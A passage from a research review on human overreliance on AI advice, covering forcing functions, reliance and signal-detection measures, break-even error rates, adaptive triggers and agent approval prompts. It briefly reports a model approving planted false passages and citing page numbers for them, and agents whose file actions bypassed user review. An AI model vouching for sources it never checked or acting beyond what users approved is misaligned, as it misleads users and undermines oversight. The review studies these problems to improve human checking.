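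Software also has difficulty detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs in which a language model compared a consultation transcript with the note. They gave each design pairs of notes that differed by one error. The models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note, much as the doctor did to find the allergy, worked better, but the more sensitive of two such methods detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions and flagged 6.2% of notes without errors.

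False alarms can be more common than this. In the cardiology study, checking software raised 606 flags, of which 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were the software's own mistakes. The rest involved differences between sources or guideline versions. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) finds that models often flag both the wrong and the corrected version of the same note, so a model can catch many errors without being able to distinguish incorrect notes from correct ones.

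Combining different kinds of check seems to help. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), researchers planted faults in the actions of clinical AI agents. Fixed rules detected 71% of the faults, a majority vote of language models detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. According to the classroom framework, asking the same model again provides much weaker evidence because its second answer shares the biases of the first.

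A model can cite a source without checking it. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from ten publications and had a model look for them. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also approved three of four random passages the researchers had inserted, and cited page numbers for two of them. If users can have an AI fill in the supporting passages on a checklist, the entries are no longer evidence that anyone checked the source.

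The effect of software flags on human reviewers is still uncertain. In a small randomised test in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed some summaries with flags for possible errors and others without. The flags covered 56.7% of the real omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. The combined 79% counts every correct flag as an omission found, but the study did not score the edited summaries or record whether the clinicians accepted each flag. Readers may also treat an unflagged passage as safe, as they did with unmarked mammograms.

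In *MUSE* (2026), a data analysis tool, the user selects a passage or result, and the software proposes three to five specific checks. It runs the one she chooses, reports whether the result passed, failed or remains inconclusive, and lists the files it used as evidence. She can open those files to check the verdict herself. But she first has to select the right passage, and a faulty one may not look suspicious in a long, fluent text.

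## Better discrimination or merely less reliance

A fall in overreliance does not show whether a forcing function has made users better at recognising the AI's mistakes or just harder to persuade. To find out, researchers also need to know how often users follow the AI's advice when it is correct.

### Measuring responses to disagreement

The simplest measures are how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch to its answer. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue in *Under what influence* that neither is enough. They analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied widely between the studies.

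Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses. The measures count only cases where the person answers first and disagrees with the AI, and where one of the two is right. If the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

| | The person switches to the AI's answer | The person keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
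| **The AI is right** | Positive AI reliance | Negative self-reliance |
| **The person is right** | Negative AI reliance | Positive self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that she adopts, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that she resists:

RAIR = positive AI reliance / (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)

RSR = positive self-reliance / (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

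Both measures require the person's unaided answer, and asking for that answer is itself a forcing function. Researchers studying advice that appears immediately therefore have to estimate the unaided answer, usually from a control group without AI.

If both measures rise, discrimination has improved. Often one rises and the other falls, and then it is less obvious what has changed. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people tell two kinds of event apart, can help. Suppose each suggestion strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right suggestions are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Her discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average right suggestion and the average wrong one, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, describes where she sets the threshold. Berger, Analytis and colleagues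 (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the standard formulas to AI advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that she follows, and F is the share of wrong advice that she follows. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means she follows right and wrong advice equally often. She leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive. Textbooks also call d′ "sensitivity", but in radiology that word means the share of cancers caught.

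Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the software on 200 cases, and each is right on 100 of them. A new interface then makes her stricter about accepting the software's advice.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (H, or RAIR) | 84% | 69% |
| Wrong advice followed (F, or 1 − RSR) | 50% | 31% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.5 | 0 |

Overreliance has fallen by more than a third, but only because she wants to be more convinced before she accepts advice. If she had instead randomly ignored a quarter of the advice she used to follow, her d′ would have dropped to about 0.65, because those rejections would have been unrelated to its quality.

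Her accuracy may rise or fall. In the example, she is right on 138 of the 200 cases instead of 134. If the software had been right on 150 of them, her right answers would have fallen from 151 to 138.

Researchers combine the two rates in several ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes some studies that add correct reliance on the AI to correct self-reliance, some that use a ratio, and some that report two separate dimensions. A sum depends on how often the AI is right, as the radiologist's totals show. A ratio can also mislead. The share of right advice she follows, divided by the share of wrong advice she follows, rises from 1.7 to 2.2 although her discrimination has not changed.

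### Three interventions tested on both kinds of error

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether changes to a language model's advice improve discrimination. They recruited 400 American adults online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the LSAT questions, the advice was right half the time.

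Some participants saw ordinary advice. The others saw one of three versions:

- A disclaimer reminded them to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words the model was least certain about.
- An "implicit answer" gave the argument or most of the calculation but left them to work out what the model was recommending.

The implicit answer is the clearest forcing function of the three, because the user has to reason before she can accept it. The disclaimer is closer to an ordinary warning. These are the results for the law-test questions, with d′ calculated here from the rounded published rates.

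| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.4 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.5 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also seem to have followed correct advice less often, though that drop was not significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio that Bo and colleagues use as their overall measure of appropriate reliance (p = 0.04).

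This exception is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every question and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. The disclaimer may have encouraged people to check the advice, but the result may also be a fluke. The study compared ratios 12 times, counting the three ways it scored the estimates, and this was the only significant improvement. The result is also based on two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the estimation task.

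On the estimates, the implicit answer led people to follow much less advice without getting any better at choosing which advice to follow, almost exactly as sceptics of forcing functions would predict. If any move towards the AI's number counts as following it, people followed unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, and helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%. Both changes were significant. By the same calculation, d′ was about 0.3 in both groups, although the ratio of the helpful rate to the unhelpful rate rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.18.

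None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy on either task. Across all the groups, participants got 36.0% of the law-test questions right on their own and 46.1% after the advice. They would have got 50% right by copying every suggestion. Reducing overreliance did not help more partly because many participants who rejected a wrong suggestion had a wrong answer of their own. Bo and colleagues count these cases as correct self-reliance because switching would not have helped, even though the final answer was still wrong.

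They calculate that participants would have scored 62.1% if they had always believed whichever of the two was right. Nobody could do that without already knowing the answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a benchmark that is easier to justify: the performance someone could achieve by optimally combining the information in the person's and the AI's predictions.

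Participants also had little sense of when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the AI. On the law-test questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones.

Everyone in the study had to answer before seeing the advice. As Bo and colleagues acknowledge, the study therefore measures what the interventions add to a design that already makes people think, so it does not show that forcing functions are useless.

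### The 2021 results reconsidered

In the 2021 meal experiment, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance without improving overall accuracy. The published averages suggest that people did not simply follow less advice.

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. With explanations, participants found the main carbohydrate source on 56% of all questions and on 8% of those the AI got wrong. With forcing, the figures were 57% and 27%. The accuracy on questions that the AI got right follows from these:

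Explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

Forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing seems to have raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise say that the forcing functions in the 2021 study reduced reliance on correct predictions.

Cognitive forcing seems to have helped participants tell the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, beyond making them rely on it less. The share who followed the AI's wrong choice of source fell from 64% to 48%, or by a quarter. If participants had also ignored a quarter of the right advice at random, the share choosing the right source when the AI suggested it would have fallen from 72% to 54%, before counting those who would have found the source anyway. Unaided participants found it on an estimated 40% of these questions, which would bring the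 figure back up to about 61%. The estimate for forcing is 67%. The signal-detection measure of discrimination, d′, rises from about 0.2 to 0.5.

So forcing probably improved discrimination in this experiment, but it also made people somewhat less willing to follow the AI. This conclusion comes from arithmetic on rounded averages that Buçinca and colleagues had statistically adjusted, so it can only illustrate the pattern. Each overall average has a standard error of about two points, so the 5-point loss could easily be zero. Most participants also saw the advice before giving any answer, so some who "followed" the AI would have chosen the same ingredient without it.

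### The break-even error rate

Whether a gain of 19 points is worth a loss of 5 depends on how often the AI is wrong. If G is the gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong and L is the loss when it is right, the two cancel out at this error rate:

break-even error rate = L / (L + G) = 5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

Forcing raises accuracy if the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate and lowers it if the error rate is below. Because of rounding alone, the true break-even rate in the 2021 experiment could be between about 16% and 25%. The table uses the central estimates and assumes that neither the gain nor the loss changes with the error rate.

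| The AI's error rate | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| 21% | 59% | 59% |
| 25% (the 2021 experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 46.4% | 51.0% |

The AI's error rate in the 2021 experiment was just above the point at which forcing neither raises nor lowers overall accuracy, which may be why accuracy hardly changed. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the same design would lower accuracy by almost four points. Planting many errors gives an experimenter enough of them to analyse, but it also makes forcing look better than it would with a more reliable tool.

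People would probably behave differently with such a tool, so the gain and loss would change. If users seldom saw a mistake, they might accept wrong advice more readily, and forcing could then help more. Or they might treat the extra step as a formality, which would reduce both the gain and the loss. Only an experiment that varies the error rate could show which effect occurs.

### When some errors cost more

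Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. A hospital might accept a few more mistakes overall if it could avoid the most harmful ones. Let C_W be the cost of a wrong decision when the AI was wrong, and C_R the cost of a wrong decision when the AI was right. The rule becomes:

break-even error rate = (L × C_R) / (L × C_R + G × C_W)

| Cost of a mistake when the AI was wrong, relative to one when it was right | Break-even error rate |
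|---|---|
| Half as much | 34% |
| The same | 21% |
| Twice as much | 12% |
| Five times as much | 5% |
| Ten times as much | 2.6% |

Based on the 2021 figures, if an AI is wrong 5% of the time, cognitive forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting a mistake did more than five times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

This is plausible in some settings. Bo and colleagues point out that errors from overreliance can do extreme damage in medicine and law, and that relying on a model can stop students from developing skills and make people's creative work more alike. They also suggest that avoiding underreliance may become the priority if AI overtakes human ability.

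High stakes do not by themselves make overreliance worse than underreliance. A radiologist can miss a cancer either by accepting the software's mistaken all-clear or by rejecting its correct warning, and the harm to the patient is the same. The harms differ systematically only if the AI tends to make different kinds of mistakes from the user.

Whether a forcing function is worthwhile depends on what the tool does. If a tool only clears images that look healthy, accepting its mistake means a missed cancer, while rejecting its correct advice usually means an unnecessary follow-up examination. Forcing may then be worthwhile even if the tool rarely errs. If a tool only flags suspicious areas, the consequences are reversed, and the same forcing function could do more harm than good because rejecting correct advice means a missed cancer.

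### When people follow too little advice

Berger and colleagues found that people trusted AI advice too little in ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and classifying reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they adopted its right answers only 34% of the time and resisted its wrong ones 80% of the time. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about 0.6, so people discriminated poorly between right and wrong advice and leaned strongly towards rejecting it. The case for making people more sceptical depends on their starting out too trusting, which is the opposite of what these data show.

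These users relied too little on the AI overall. In Berger and colleagues' model, the best criterion is neutral when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and it shifts towards acceptance as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. A forcing function that made these users stricter about accepting advice would have worsened this under-reliance. In several of the datasets, they had answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

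Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require people to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In simulations using existing data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

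The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. That is a d′ of almost 0.5, hardly better than that of the people who saw the advice. Most of the improvement seems to have come from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

Accuracy can also rise without better discrimination when a design makes people trust the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of the cars they saw. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation.

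| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The extra information made people follow more advice, both right and wrong. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right three quarters of the time, so a one-point increase in how often people followed right advice raised accuracy three times as much as a one-point increase in how often they followed wrong advice lowered it. Accepting all the advice would have given 75% accuracy. Mishra and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean the share of correct decisions, and by that measure the explanations helped. They add that participants did not get better at telling right advice from wrong.

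These explanations improved accuracy but also increased overreliance, the reverse of the 2021 problem. A paper that reported only one of these measures would have made them look either successful or harmful, depending on which it chose.

### Designs that improved discrimination

In several studies described earlier, people did follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. The d′ values here are again calculated from the published percentages. For the residents, the first column shows how often they were correct when the suggestion was correct.

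| Change | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical residents reflected on a suggested diagnosis | 49% → 62% | 26% → 18% | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| People solving puzzles received a bonus and feedback | 88% → 92% | 80% → 58% | 0.3 → 1.2 |
| Answers to factual questions came with sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% | −0.3 → 0.2 |

The studies measured reliance differently, so only values in the same row are comparable. The rates also include cases where people would have reached the AI's answer on their own, so a higher d′ may partly reflect improvement at the task itself, as it probably does for the puzzles.

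Only the residents' reflection is a forcing procedure, and the residents had enough medical training to judge the evidence it made them look for. The sources and the feedback gave people information from outside the AI's answer. A user without such knowledge or information has few ways to tell which suggestions to doubt, even when asked to think harder.

Mishra and colleagues mention two more promising results. In one study, showing people which features had influenced the AI's prediction led them to adopt more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. In the other, people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed any disagreements with the AI. This improved appropriate reliance compared with ordinary explanations. The procedure is also a forcing function, and it is more specific than a wait or a button because it directs users to the part of the problem where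 they and the AI disagree.

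## Forcing only in risky or uncertain cases

An adaptive design applies a forcing function only when a trigger (a signal about the case or the user) suggests that it will help. If a radiologist's software is wrong on only one mammogram in 20, making her give her own answer first on every case may do more harm than good. Prompting less often also saves time and may slow habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt the more they see it.

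### The decision to interrupt

An adaptive system repeats the same steps for each case:

1. Estimate the chance that the AI's advice is wrong.
2. Estimate how much more likely this user is to get the case right if she has to think about it.
3. Compare the expected gain with the cost, which includes any correct advice she might reject.
4. Apply the forcing function or show the advice as usual, and update the estimates if the right answer becomes known.

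This amounts to applying the break-even rule to one case at a time. The system should interrupt when

p × G > (1 − p) × L + k

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, G and L are this particular user's gain and loss, as defined in the break-even rule, and k is the burden of the interruption in the same units. Suppose p is 30%, G is 19 percentage points and L is 5. The expected gain is 5.7 points and the expected loss is 3.5, so forcing is worthwhile unless k is more than 2.2 points. If the user knows too little to spot the mistake, G might be only 4 points. The expected gain is then 1.2 points, which is less than the expected loss, so the system should not interrupt her even though the advice is just as likely to be wrong.

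Some systems learn this comparison from data. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes one that infers a user's cognitive limits, weighs the benefit of helping against the drawbacks of intervening, and can leave the user alone. It gives hints rather than forcing the user to reason, but a system for timing forcing functions could work the same way.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an AI gives advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong on 50 of them. G and L are again 19 and 5 points, the estimates from the 2021 meal experiment. The selective trigger in the table fires on 60% of the wrong advice and 10% of the right advice.

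| | Interruptions | Correct decisions gained | Correct decisions lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force every case | 1,000 | 9.5 | 47.5 | −38 |
| Selective trigger | 125 | 5.7 | 4.75 | about +1 |
| Perfect trigger | 50 | 9.5 | 0 | +9.5 |

The selective trigger avoids nearly all the harm of forcing every case, but it gains only about one correct decision per 125 interruptions. With these numbers, a trigger produces a net gain only if it fires more than five times as often on wrong advice as on right advice. This one fires six times as often, which is already hard to achieve.

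Forcing is easier to justify when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does five times as much harm, forcing every case causes as much harm as it prevents, while the selective trigger prevents harm equal to that of about 24 rejections of right advice.

### What can trigger a prompt

| Trigger | Why it might justify forcing | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | The advice is more likely to be wrong | The AI is confident and wrong |
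| High estimated human skill | The user could probably do better alone | Her past cases differ from this one |
| Very high trust | She may accept the advice without checking | The AI deserves her trust |
| High stakes | A mistake would do more harm | The advice is right, or she could not catch the mistake |
| Haste | She may not be checking | She has recognised an easy case |

AI confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends calibrating a language model's confidence on inputs similar to those it will receive in use. The paper also describes KnowNo, a system that asks the user whenever more than one possible action qualifies. In an experiment with 192 people answering medical questions, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing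 a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail changed how much people relied on its answers and verified them.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed three tasks with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the response, while those who overrelied kept going back to the chatbot's responses. A system could use such patterns to decide when to intervene, but a pattern found over a whole task may appear too late to prevent a particular mistake.

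### Comparing the person with the AI

Low AI confidence is a poor reason to make someone rely on her own judgment if she is even less likely than the AI to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) therefore built a system, described in *Who Should I Trust*, that estimates how likely the AI and the person each are to be right in each case. Participants predicted whether a person in an American dataset earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours.

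Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The system turned those judgments into a set of if-then rules, which the participant could edit. For a new case, it found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked whether the participant's rules would have got them right. The estimated chance that the participant would be right was the average over those ten cases of

w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5

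The weight w is 2 / (2 + d), where d measures how different the old case is from the new one. An identical case counts fully, and the more a case differs, the closer its score is to 0.5, whether the rules get it right or wrong. For example, if all ten cases are at a distance of 2, w is 0.5, so each case the rules get right scores 0.75 and each one they get wrong scores 0.25. With eight right and two wrong, the estimate is 65%. If the AI's confidence is 60%, the system treats the participant as the better judge.

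In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with participants' actual accuracy (r = 0.48). In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, the method identified the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a simple rule of following the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right in 70% of cases. The adaptive workflow, the clearest forcing function, made participants answer before seeing the advice when the system rated them above the AI, and showed the advice immediately when it rated the AI higher.

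| Design | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with both estimates displayed | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Explanation always shown, recommendation hidden when the person rated higher | 75.4% |

Only the adaptive workflow led to significantly more accurate decisions than showing the AI's confidence (p = 0.027). Its users agreed less with wrong advice, and their agreement with right advice did not differ significantly. That suggests they were better at telling when to rely on the AI, although right advice had little room to improve accuracy, because people without AI already got about 80% of those cases right.

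No group had to answer first on every case, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from choosing the right cases or just from making people answer first on some of them. Because the AI was wrong 30% of the time, making people answer first on every case might also have worked.

### Responding to trust

A user's trust can change within a session while her skill stays about the same. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. For each problem, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one.

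Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the system intervene when trust fell below 5 or rose above 8. It gave an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high.

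Each intervention reduced the error it targeted. The researchers then tested both together, using a real language model (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and 30 people per group. The table covers problems where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

| | Same assistance throughout | Assistance adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Rejected right advice, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
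| Correct final answers, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These explanations also gave people new information, so the results do not show the effect of forcing alone. A separate experiment with the science questions used only delays. When trust was high, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before giving a final answer, and this reduced overreliance. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help.

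Srinivasan and Thomason compared adaptive explanations with explanations on every problem, and the adaptive ones generally worked better. Counter-arguments on every problem made people do worse when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident. But no group had to pause on every problem, so it is unclear whether the timing of the pauses mattered.

The comparisons at high and low trust are also less reliable than they look. Trust changed during the session, partly in response to the assistance, so the groups' high-trust moments may have involved different kinds of people and problems. When the researchers averaged the results by person, most of these comparisons had fewer than ten people with enough data.

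In daily use, a system would seldom have trust ratings or immediate feedback. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from the preceding interactions, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. None had an F1 score above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting very high or very low trust. F1 combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

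Without feedback about the model's failures, the trigger for forcing might fire almost constantly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) concludes that people highly trust language models even before using one, and need feedback about its failures to rely on it less. Even after hearing that a model had argued for a false answer four times in a row, participants who had been unsure of their own answers were persuaded by it 61% of the time.

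### Learning which help to give

Designers can let an algorithm learn the trigger instead of choosing it in advance. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm that learned from records of earlier decisions which assistance worked best in each situation. The options were no assistance, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both on request.

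The records came from 142 people who had chosen the better of two exercise plans for fictional characters, with varying assistance. The algorithm sorted the situations into 64 types according to the person's need for cognition, initial knowledge and record on the relevant topic, as well as the topic itself and whether the AI was right. For each type of situation and form of assistance, it kept a score Q, which it updated after each recorded answer:

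new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α controls how far one answer moves the score Q. If Q is 0.60 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises Q to 0.64. Over many answers, Q approaches the share of people who answered correctly with that form of assistance. The system then gives each new user the form with the highest score for her situation. This version counts only immediate accuracy, while the general method also counts later rewards.

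In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people using this version were significantly more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition got 75% right, while the AI alone got 71%. In the second experiment, participants with a low need for cognition got 77% right, while the AI alone got 73%.

However, the algorithm had access to whether the AI was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. Much of the improvement came from withholding advice when it was wrong, and a real tool that could detect its errors this well would correct them. The results are better read as an estimate of what a perfect error detector could achieve. Even then, the two groups that outperformed the AI did so by less than four points.

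When the AI was wrong, the algorithm also often chose the request button for people with a low need for cognition. They clicked it only 21% of the time, so the button worked mainly by keeping them from seeing the wrong advice.

### When an agent should ask

The user of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, also has to decide whether to let it act, often before she can see the result. A request for approval becomes a cognitive forcing function only if it prompts her to reason about the action, and she may click a bare "Allow?" button without doing so.

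Many agent designs use the stakes of an action to decide when to ask the user for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that classifies each action by how much damage it could do and whether it could be undone. The system blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing agent that can, by default, edit files in the user's project without asking. It needs approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter its own permissions. It also asks before submitting any job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

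These rules don't require an estimate of whether the agent is wrong, so the user still gets to review a risky action when the agent is confident but mistaken. But they let through small mistakes that could add up, and they can still produce too many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through automatically, sometimes because users had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

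*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage the agent can do. Screening each action for risk could in principle keep prompts rare without a sandbox, but the paper found no commercial product that used this method.

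For long tasks, a system can also choose when to ask the user to check its work. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 26 steps. A check at step 10 would reduce that to six. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time for confirming, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The comparison does not show whether the model's timing was better than checks at arbitrary intervals.

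### Confident errors and silence

Even well-calibrated confidence can be a poor trigger. In the final 20 cases of Ma's experiment, the AI was wrong on six, two of them with confidence above 70%. A trigger set at 70% would have fired on 67% of the wrong advice and 43% of the right advice. At those rates, the 1,000-case example would have about 440 interruptions and a net loss of 14 correct decisions. A more accurate AI would have a different spread of confidence, but that confidence would still need to separate right from wrong advice much better than this.

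Srinivasan and Thomason's test with a language model had a similar gap. To find a counter-argument, their system generated ten lines of reasoning and searched them for one that reached the other answer. If all ten reached the same wrong answer, the system had no counter-argument to show.

An adaptive system may also make the errors it misses harder to catch, because users can take the absence of a prompt as approval. In the 1,000-case example, 875 suggestions arrive without a prompt, and 855 of them, or 97.7%, are right. Treating a missing prompt as approval is therefore usually sensible and might even raise overall accuracy, since users would reject correct advice less often. But users would have even less reason to check the 20 suggestions that are wrong. If those include the most harmful mistakes, the harm could outweigh a small gain in average accuracy.

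None of the experiments on the three adaptive systems tested this directly. One of Ma's participants described paying closer attention when asked to answer first, but said that when the recommendation came first, "I more or less yielded to the AI's judgment." Anchoring could also explain that deference. The mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the software marked nothing are a closer parallel, although they were responding to missing advice rather than a missing prompt.

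Researchers could show two groups the same advice without prompts and tell only one group that the system interrupts doubtful cases. If that group followed more of the wrong advice, they probably took the lack of a prompt as a sign that the advice was right. A designer could also add prompts to a small random sample of the cases the system doesn't flag. Users would then find the lack of a prompt less reassuring, and their answers would help show how many errors the system was missing.

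### Being estimated

A system has to collect evidence about a user to estimate her skill, and she may not welcome the estimate. Among the 59 people who saw Ma's estimates directly, 14 doubted them, 15 ignored them and five said that low estimates had reduced their confidence. Most participants still found it acceptable for a system to estimate their skill, and they accepted this more readily when the estimate only changed the order of the steps than when it appeared on the screen.

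A hidden skill estimate is less discouraging but harder to challenge. If the system underrates a radiologist, it will show her the advice first on cases where she would have done better alone, and she may never learn why. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users when an assistant is modelling their trust. Employees might also object to a skill estimate because an employer could use it to judge their performance. Ma's participants were anonymous online workers predicting strangers' incomes, so their acceptance is weak evidence of how doctors would feel.

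## Time, workload and who benefits

Interrupting people less often saves time, but a designer also needs to know how much time and effort each interruption takes. A 30-second wait takes a radiologist almost no effort, while writing down why she accepts a suggested category takes both time and effort. She may still dislike the wait more, because she sees no benefit from it.

### Measuring time, effort and dislike

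Time is the easiest of these to measure, because software can log the seconds between showing a case and receiving an answer. To measure workload, researchers usually have to ask participants, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the person felt), performance, effort and frustration. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025), a study of a tool for programmers, uses the simplest scoring method, which is to average the six scales. Participants' average ratings ranged from 15.91 out of 100 for performance to 29.55 for mental demand, and their overall workload was 21.06.

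An overall score can hide the effect of a forcing function. If a wait raised frustration by 30 points and changed nothing else, the total would rise by only five points.

Many researchers use a shorter measure, such as the single statement about difficulty in the 2021 meal experiment. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), in which participants answered before seeing the AI's response, used three questions about mental burden. The researchers asked these questions only after the last task so that they would not influence participants' decisions. However, one rating for a whole session cannot show which step people found tiring.

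Workload often changes when completion time does not. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI help reduced workload on 15 tasks but significantly changed completion time on only three. People may therefore feel that a forcing function has taken away much of the AI's benefit even if it adds only a few seconds.

Help can also make people feel more rushed. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compared people who solved puzzles alone, people who could click a button to request an AI move, and people who had the AI step in after a pause whose length they had set. Average temporal demand, the NASA-TLX rating of time pressure, was 4.5 without help, 5.4 with the button and 5.5 with the timer. The overall difference was barely significant, no two groups differed significantly, and the other NASA-TLX scales showed no difference.

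### Answering first under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured how many seconds answering first adds. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

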